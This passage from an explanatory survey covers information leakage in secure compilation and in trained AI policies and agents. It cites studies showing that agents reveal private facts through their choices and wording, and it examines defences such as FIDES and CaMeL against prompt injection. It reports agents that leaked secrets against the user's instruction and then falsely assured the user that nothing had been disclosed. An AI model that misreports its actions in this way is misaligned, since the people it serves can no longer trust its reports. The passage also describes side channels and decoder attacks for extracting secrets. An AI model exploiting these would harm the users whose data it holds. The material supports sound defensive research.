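| Simulation proof | 848 | 620 |
| Time taken | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |

The additional security checks account for only about 5% of the proof lines for ARINC 653 and 6% for the auction. This suggests that developers who already have to prove correctness can include security with little extra work. But these models are small, and Sun and colleagues translated the avionics standard's pseudocode and ordinary language into a model by hand. Unlike the seL4 proof, their proof does not show that any operating system in use is secure. It is also easy to see which step should correspond to the specification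 in systems that protect their data with locks.

### Compilers

Compiling secure source code can make it insecure, because the compiler may reorder instructions or delete those that do not affect the program's output. Namjoshi and Tabajara give the example of a program that reads a secret key into the variable x, uses it, and then sets x to 0 to erase the key. If the rest of the program never uses x, many compilers delete the erasure as unnecessary. The program's output is the same, but the key stays in memory, where an attacker may find it.

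Programmers can tell some compilers to keep such an instruction, but the commands for this differ between compilers and may not prevent other leaks. Researchers can prove that a small compiler designed for verification always preserves security. Namjoshi and Tabajara consider this infeasible for GCC and LLVM, widely used compilers with millions of lines of code. They propose checking the result each time the compiler runs. For every optimisation, the compiler produces a witness, a relation between the states of the original program and those of the optimised one. A separate program checks this relation. The check fails if the compiler makes a mistake, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

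Noninterference compares two runs, so the witness must relate pairs of runs too. It also includes an automaton that follows both runs and reaches an alarm state if they violate the security requirement. The checker must establish that:

- the initial states of the optimised and original programs are related;
- whenever a pair of runs of the optimised program takes a step, a pair of runs of the original can take a step with the same inputs, and the resulting states are again related;
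- if the automaton reaches an alarm state for the optimised program, it also does so for the original.

Every leak in the optimised program then has a counterpart in the original. If the original has no leaks, neither does the optimised program.

Namjoshi and Tabajara illustrate this with a compiler that calculates constant values in advance:

| Line | Original program | Optimised program |
|---|---|---|
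| 1 | Set x to the secret input | Set x to the secret input |
| 2 | Set y to 42 | Set y to 42 |
| 3 | Set z to y − 41 | Set z to 1 |
| 4 | Set x to x × (z − 1) | Set x to 0 |

The attacker sees the memory when the program ends. In both versions, x is 0, y is 42 and z is 1 at that point, whatever the secret was. The witness requires the two programs to be at the same line with the same values. It also requires y to be 42 before line 3, z to be 1 before line 4 and x to be 0 at the end. An automatic solver can check these equations. The compiler can produce the witness easily because it already needed the equations to make the optimisation.

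No such witness exists for the deleted erasure if the attacker can see the final memory. Two runs of the optimised program with different keys leave different values in x, while the original always leaves 0. But if the attacker model includes only the program's normal output, the two versions look the same and the check succeeds. As with the "queue full" reply, the proof can detect a leak only if the model includes what the attacker sees.

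Namjoshi and Tabajara also explain why requiring a compiler to keep secure programs secure is not enough. A program that stops if its key is invalid reveals whether the key is valid, so it does not satisfy noninterference. A compiler could make this program expose the whole key and still meet the requirement, because the program was not secure to begin with. Namjoshi and Tabajara therefore require each leak in the optimised program to match a leak of the same type, with the same inputs, in the original.

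For possibilistic definitions of security, the compiler must provide a second relation, a bisimulation, under which the original and optimised programs can each match every step of the other. Generalized noninterference, for instance, requires certain runs to exist, and the ordinary witness would not prevent an optimisation from removing them. The bisimulation prevents this, but it also stops the compiler from settling choices that the source code leaves open for each input.

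The approach suits compilers because developers can combine the witnesses for successive optimisations into one for the whole sequence. In earlier work on correctness alone, a checker took about 1,500 lines, most of which could be reused for other optimisations, whereas a full proof of one transformation had taken about 10,000. Namjoshi and Tabajara had not yet built their security checks into a production compiler. They also left open whether every secure optimisation has a witness, and how to decide whether a variable that the compiler introduces should count as High or Low.

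Their rules work best when the original and optimised programs are in the same language and face the same attacker. The last stage of compilation, which produces machine code, can expose details that do not exist in the source language. The seL4 project handled this stage with a separate proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how it shows that the kernel's machine code correctly implements the meaning of its C code, so the kernel's correctness does not depend on trusting the compiler.

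## Can a trained policy leak while obeying its specification?

In many AI systems, training settles choices that the specification leaves open, as a compiler does for source code. A learned policy is a function from what a system observes to its actions, or to probabilities over them. Developers may restrict the policy to a list of permitted actions, but if the list permits several in the same situation, training determines how likely the policy is to take each one. The list does not prevent those likelihoods from depending on a secret that the system observes.

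A little notation makes the parallel with the refinement paradox exact. Write x for what Low can already see, h for the secret, A(x) for the set of permitted actions, and π(a | x, h) for the probability that the policy takes action a. The policy obeys its specification if, for all x and h,

π(a | x, h) > 0 only when a is in A(x).

It keeps the secret if, for all x, a, h and h′,

π(a | x, h) = π(a | x, h′).

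The first condition implies the second only if A(x) never contains more than one action. In McIver and Morgan's probabilistic model, an open choice allows any probabilities, which can differ for each secret, so every policy that obeys the list refines it. Applying their result to learned policies is an inference from the definitions.

More abstract specifications can have the same gap. Suppose developers draw a boundary around an AI system and require that information from inside reach the outside only through the system's permitted actions. This rules out a leak through a shared file, for example. But if a secret determines which permitted action the system takes, the action can reveal the secret. The system still meets the requirement, because the secret affects the outside world only through that action.

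### A choice between two free slots

Suppose an assistant arranges meetings for its user. Two slots are free, and the specification lets the assistant offer either. The secret is whether the user has a clinic visit that week, which the assistant knows and the person receiving the offer must not learn. After training, the assistant behaves as follows:

| Does the user have a clinic visit? | Probability of offering the first slot | Probability of offering the second slot |
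|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This can happen without anyone intending it. In the training data, people with medical appointments might have accepted first slots more often, so a policy that favoured those slots for them would have earned more reward.

Every offer is permitted, but if the chance of a visit is initially 50%, someone who receives the first slot and guesses "visit" is right 80% of the time. One offer removes 0.278 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty. If the assistant makes five independent offers while the secret stays the same, guessing from the majority of them is right 94% of the time, and together they remove about 0.76 bits.

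The assistant even satisfies possibilistic noninterference, because both offers are possible whether or not the user has a visit. A policy that always offered the first slot to users with a visit and the second to everyone else would fail that test, but it would also obey the specification.

A rarer secret can leak without making the observer's best guess any more accurate. If only 10% of users have a clinic visit, an offer of the first slot raises the probability of a visit to about 31%, so "no visit" is still the better guess. Three such offers in a row raise the probability to about 88%.

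### Comparing runs that differ only in the secret

A monitor that examined every offer would find nothing wrong, because both slots are free, the specification permits both, and neither offer mentions a clinic. Access to the user's records wouldn't help the monitor, since the specification also permits offering the first slot to someone with a clinic visit. If half of all users have a visit, the assistant offers the first slot half the time, so the overall statistics can look the same as if it had flipped a fair coin.

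A tester can expose the leak by changing only the secret. Suppose the tester gives the assistant the same request and the same two free slots 20 times with a clinic visit and 20 times without. On average, the assistant offers the first slot 16 times in one set and 4 times in the other. That difference is nearly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting smaller leaks takes many more runs. If the probabilities of offering the first slot were 0.52 and 0.48, the tester would need about 1,250 runs of each kind for the expected difference to be even twice its standard error.

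Matching runs properly is also hard. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compares 244 pairs of runs in which groups of language-model agents held different private values but never stated them. A simple classifier used 33 structural features of each run to distinguish the two runs in a pair. In one condition it was right about 57% of the time, which was statistically distinguishable from chance. But further checks suggested that the features reflected the scenario and the type of task rather than the private value. The paper therefore treats the result as confounded and, according to it, a definitive test would require generating the runs in random order or repeating each scenario.

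### Limiting leakage during training

Training can leave a choice open without anyone noticing, whether or not anyone has written a specification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew attention to models that are equally accurate but differ in what training left open. For example, two versions of the assistant might arrange the same number of meetings, although only one used the clinic visit to choose a slot. Counting the meetings would not distinguish them.

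In the same year, Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, proposed making secrecy part of the training objective. One of their examples is a virtual assistant that sends emails and makes appointments without revealing private facts about its owner. The policy should earn as much reward as possible, subject to

I(aₜ; uₜ) < εₜ at every time step t.

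Here uₜ is the sensitive information, aₜ is the action, and I, their mutual information, measures leakage as a drop in entropy.

The first test used an assistant that connects its owner to websites. The owner has one of four internet addresses, and each site has four mirrors, or copies. The mirror that matches the owner's address is the fastest, so using it earns the most reward, but the choice reveals the address. The assistant can also use one of its ten steps to buy a VPN, a service that makes all the mirrors reasonably fast from then on.

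Without the privacy limit, the assistant always picked the matching mirror. Each action revealed 1.38 nats about the address, almost the maximum of 1.39 nats (2 bits) for four equally likely addresses. With the limit, it bought the VPN and then used the same mirror whatever the address. The leakage fell to 0.0047 nats.

The policy learned to change its situation so that it no longer needed the secret to perform well. Cundy and Ermon compared it with an existing method that adds noise during learning. At its highest noise level, that method still leaked 0.11 nats and earned a reward of 7.5, while their policy earned 8.1, the best possible under the limit.

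The training method relies on an estimate of the leakage, and that estimate can be wrong. In another test, a controller was trained to keep a particle near a central point without revealing one of the particle's coordinates. A second model estimated the leakage by predicting the coordinate from the controller's actions, assuming that the coordinate's values followed a bell curve. By this estimate, training reduced the leakage to zero. A more flexible estimate showed that leakage rose again in later steps, when the values no longer followed a bell curve.

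The limit also covers only one action at a time. Suppose an assistant twice offers a user one of two time slots. It picks the first offer at random, then repeats it if the user has a clinic visit and switches to the other slot if not. Each offer is equally likely to be either slot, with or without a visit, so I(aₜ; uₜ) is zero both times. But anyone who sees both offers can tell whether the user has a visit. Cundy and Ermon note that protecting against an observer who sees the whole sequence requires a stronger limit, and they give a way to train for one.

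### Do language-model agents leak through their choices?

Many tests of AI agents' privacy use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. Under this account, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on social norms and on who sends it, who receives it and whom it concerns. These tests often check for disclosure in words. CI-Work, as *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes it, simulates office tasks in which an agent must pass on essential entries and withhold sensitive ones. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines an agent's final response for sensitive conclusions drawn from several sources. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), an agent helping to plan a Saturday car journey sent a household member a message that revealed someone else's fertility appointment.

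None of these checks would catch the assistant with two slots, whose offers don't mention the secret. *CalBench* (2026) comes closer to that case. Its agents arrange meetings from private calendars, and it measures what others can infer from statements about availability and cost, and from unnecessary details.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that mainly concerns agents' choices. An agent learns a private fact about its user while completing a task on one website, then completes a task on a second website. The second site offers one option for each possible value of the fact and at least one general option. For example, an agent reads that its user belongs to a trade union and later registers the user for a community event. It can register through the union, through another organisation or without naming any organisation. Every option completes the registration.

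The user has also told the agent not to tell any website about other accounts or personal details. The second site doesn't ask for the secret or try to manipulate the agent, and its operator sees only which option the agent picks.

Shahriar and colleagues ran 9,760 sessions with six models on 100 tasks. In some sessions, the agent skipped the first website and so never learned the secret. They also varied the secret and shuffled the options, so that a preference for a particular label or position would not look like a leak. The results were as follows:

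| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which agents holding a secret picked the option that matched it | 61.1% |
| Rate at which they picked an option when they held a different secret | 1.2% |
| Sessions in which agents holding a secret picked a general option | 31.2% |
| Sessions in which agents without a secret picked a general option | 87.2% |

In the trade-union example, agents that had read the user's affiliation picked the matching route in 90.3% of sessions.

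Agents often failed to treat the choice itself as a disclosure. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7% of them. After 34.5% of all leaks, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. One agent told its user that it had used the name of a subscription plan "only internally", to pick the correct guide, but opening that guide revealed the plan.

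This is good evidence that agents' choices can depend on a secret even when the task doesn't require it. It fits the refinement paradox less exactly, because the user had forbidden disclosure. An agent that registers through the union arguably breaks that instruction, so not every option was permitted. The options also name the secret, which makes the leak much easier to detect than one through a choice between two ordinary meeting times. The websites were also simple ones that the researchers had built for the purpose.

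Real browsing may offer many more signals. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) identifies six behavioural channels through which an agent's web use can reveal its private context. The agent repeatedly reads a page, reasons about it and decides what to open next, and private information can influence each decision.

An agent's wording can leak secrets in a similar way. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. They made ordinary, unrelated requests and trained a separate decoder for each model to work out the number from the replies. All eight models refused every direct request for the secret. But with two-digit secrets, the decoders recovered every number in the test set from two models. With four-digit secrets, the best result was 82%, for Claude Opus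 4.6, while the decoders did no better than chance against two other models. These are the best results over many prompts and decoders, so they show what a well-prepared attacker can achieve, not how much a typical reply reveals.

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak partly to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid a value it must protect. For example, if a model is asked for random digits and never outputs 7, the omission suggests that 7 is part of the secret. Instructing a model to protect a number can therefore help reveal it. The attack works only if the instruction singles out a particular value and the attacker knows how many digits it has.

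They also tested whether an assistant doing routine writing tasks leaked personal facts from its memory, using 15 kinds of facts, such as health conditions. A language model that judged whether the text disclosed a fact detected 8.2% of the facts that were present, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false-alarm rate, a decoder trained on the assistant's outputs detected 14.0%. A judge that looks only for disclosure in words can therefore miss information that the text carries.

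### Fixing the choice in advance

Developers can stop the two-slot leak by specifying how to choose the slot. They could require the assistant to offer the earlier slot, or have a random number generator with no access to the user's data pick one. Neither rule makes the assistant less useful if both slots suit everyone equally well.

This doesn't work for every task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if a single sequence of actions solves it whatever the agent's data contain. Developers can fix the actions for such a task in advance. Other tasks require an agent to adapt to what it reads. For example, an assistant that may offer only free times can't make the same offer for two users who have no free time in common, so its offers must reveal something about each user's calendar.

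If an agent's behaviour has to depend on a secret, adding noise can make the dependence harder to detect. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) studies a buyer whose offers rise towards a private maximum budget according to a fixed formula. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, three kinds of attacker estimated the budget from the offers and other visible behaviour. They came within the required margin 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for an attacker who always guessed the average budget. When Rani added random amounts to the offers, the three attackers' success rate fell to between 33% and 40%, and the share of successful negotiations fell from 97.0% to 90.4%.

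These attackers had trained only on offers without noise, which probably made the defence look stronger than it would be against attackers who knew about it. The noise also shrinks to zero by the last permitted round, when the formula sets the offer to the whole budget, so a negotiation that goes on that long reveals the budget exactly. Rani acknowledges another leak. The buyer cuts any offer above the budget back to the budget, and an attacker may notice this ceiling.

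### Hiding the secret from the policy

Cundy and Ermon explain that removing a secret from the policy's input isn't enough, because other inputs may be correlated with it. In their example of an algorithm that assigns work shifts, employees' availability and performance may indicate their medical condition.

Suppose the assistant with two slots cannot see clinic visits but can see whether the user has asked for a quiet week. If 90% of users with a visit have asked for one, and only 10% of other users have, the request is a good substitute for the secret. An assistant that offers the first slot with probability 0.8 after such a request and 0.2 otherwise will offer it to 74% of users with a visit and 26% of the rest. Hiding the visit from the assistant only reduces the accuracy of a guess about the visit from 80% to 74%.

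Some systems filter information before an agent sees it. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AirGapAgent, in which one model selects the user data that a task needs and another deals with outsiders. In the scheduling tasks of *PiSAs* (2026), a sanitised note leaves out a medical or legal reason and keeps only its effect on the schedule. The agent then can't state the reason, but if certain effects usually have the same cause, a choice based on them may still reveal the reason.

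Filtering can still reduce leaks considerably. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, agents were more likely to leak a secret if the first task had required them to use it. They wrote the secret in their notes in 93.3% of those sessions, compared with 25.5% of sessions where the task didn't require it. Once the secret was in the notes, they leaked it more than 80% of the time in both cases. Keeping unnecessary facts out of an agent's notes therefore seems worthwhile, although clearing the notes entirely would prevent the agent from doing tasks that depend on earlier information.

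### Training for hyperproperties

Secrecy is a requirement on sets of runs, and some training methods can now handle such requirements. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains policies on requirements written in HyperLTL, a logic that can refer to several traces at once. A formula can require that for every trace τ₁ there exists a trace τ₂ related to it in a certain way. The method replaces "there exists" with a function that produces τ₂ from τ₁. It then scores how well sampled traces satisfy the formula and uses the score as a reward.

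In one of their examples, a firefighting robot and a medical robot share a burning area. For every route the firefighting robot might take, the medical robot needs a route that reaches all the victims, stays close to the firefighting robot and enters no fire zone before that robot has put out the fire. The other tests they list include a treasure-hunting task and a mathematical puzzle, but none is about keeping secrets.

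Applying the method to secrecy would not be straightforward because it trains a separate policy for each trace in the formula. That suits two robots, but secrecy compares two runs of the *same* policy. Suppose the formula required every offer to a user with a clinic visit to have a matching offer to a user without one. The second policy could learn to copy the first policy's offers, and the formula would then hold even if the deployed assistant leaked the secret every time.

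Even with a single policy, the choice of formula matters. The leaking assistant, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, already satisfies a requirement that a matching run exist. A stricter formula could require any two runs to produce the same offer. If one user has a visit and the other does not, the leaking assistant makes them the same offer 32% of the time, compared with 50% for an assistant that flips a fair coin and 100% for one that always offers the first slot. Training for agreement would therefore favour a constant offer over a fair coin, although both are secure. Observational determinism rejects harmless variation because it is strict in the same way. Maximising the probability that a requirement holds also does not guarantee that it always will.

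### Controlling information outside the model

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks its actions before they take effect. It came largely from work on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in an email or on a web page. In 2025, Costa and colleagues presented FIDES, a system that labels data by who may read it and whether its source is trusted. The labels stay with the data through the agent's steps. Before the agent uses a tool, such as one that sends messages, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests.

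FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that if an agent's secret data change but its public data do not, carrying out the same sequence of steps has the same public effect. The definition does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the order of tool calls may leak information and that timing lies outside their model.

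In the two-slot example, whether the leak is blocked can depend on how the tools are designed. Suppose the assistant has seen the clinic visit and offers a slot by calling a tool with the argument "first" or "second". The argument carries a secret label, so Costa and colleagues' confidentiality rule would block the call. But if each slot has its own tool that takes no arguments, the rule allows either call, because it checks only arguments. The choice of tool then reveals as much as the argument would have.

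Costa and colleagues considered enforcing noninterference but thought it too restrictive. It would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool with a publicly visible effect after using one that might read a secret. For example, an assistant that had checked a private calendar could not then send an offer.

FIDES can also store secrets in variables that the main model cannot read. When the agent needs information from a variable, a separate model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which limits how much each answer reveals. But a single yes-or-no answer is enough to reveal whether the user has a clinic visit.

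CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data in a similar way. One model makes a plan from the user's request, another processes untrusted content, and software checks every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences and only modestly less useful.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), of the security company SentinelAI, point out that these checks alone do not block indirect leaks. If a plan opens a harmless web page as many times as the value of a secret number, the site's access log reveals the number. An error that occurs only for certain secrets reveals one bit, and differences in running time can reveal more. They suggest limiting such loops, combining repeated requests into one and making operations take the same time whatever the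 secret, but they do not show that these measures work in CaMeL.

Checks on the content of messages have a similar gap. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which examines each attempt to write or share data. It allows trusted destinations and blocks untrusted ones. In other cases, a language model compares the message with the private records that its recipient is not allowed to see. An offer of the first slot contains nothing from those records, so the comparison would find no match.

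### Testing one fixed policy

The parallel with the refinement paradox is weaker in one important respect. A proof about a specification has to cover every program developers might later write, but once training ends there is only one policy, with definite probabilities for its actions. Developers can run that policy with different secrets and compare its choices, instead of having to show that every policy the specification permits would keep the secret.

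However, they can test it only on a sample of inputs. Suppose they compare the policy's behaviour with and without the secret in each of 1,000 randomly chosen situations and find no difference. With 95% confidence, the policy behaves differently in at most about 0.3% of situations of that kind. Over a million uses, that could still mean 3,000 leaks. The calculation also assumes that the test would reveal every difference, but a slight preference for one slot might appear only after hundreds of repetitions. The 0.3% limit also doesn't apply to situations unlike those in the sample.

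A test of one kind of secret may also be a poor guide to others. Shahriar and colleagues measured how much more often agents picked the option matching a secret when they knew it than when they didn't. The difference averaged 83 percentage points for ten kinds of secret, including occupations and subscription plans, but only 2.6 points for the user's bank. Developers would therefore need to test each kind of secret separately, and repeat the tests whenever further training changes the policy.
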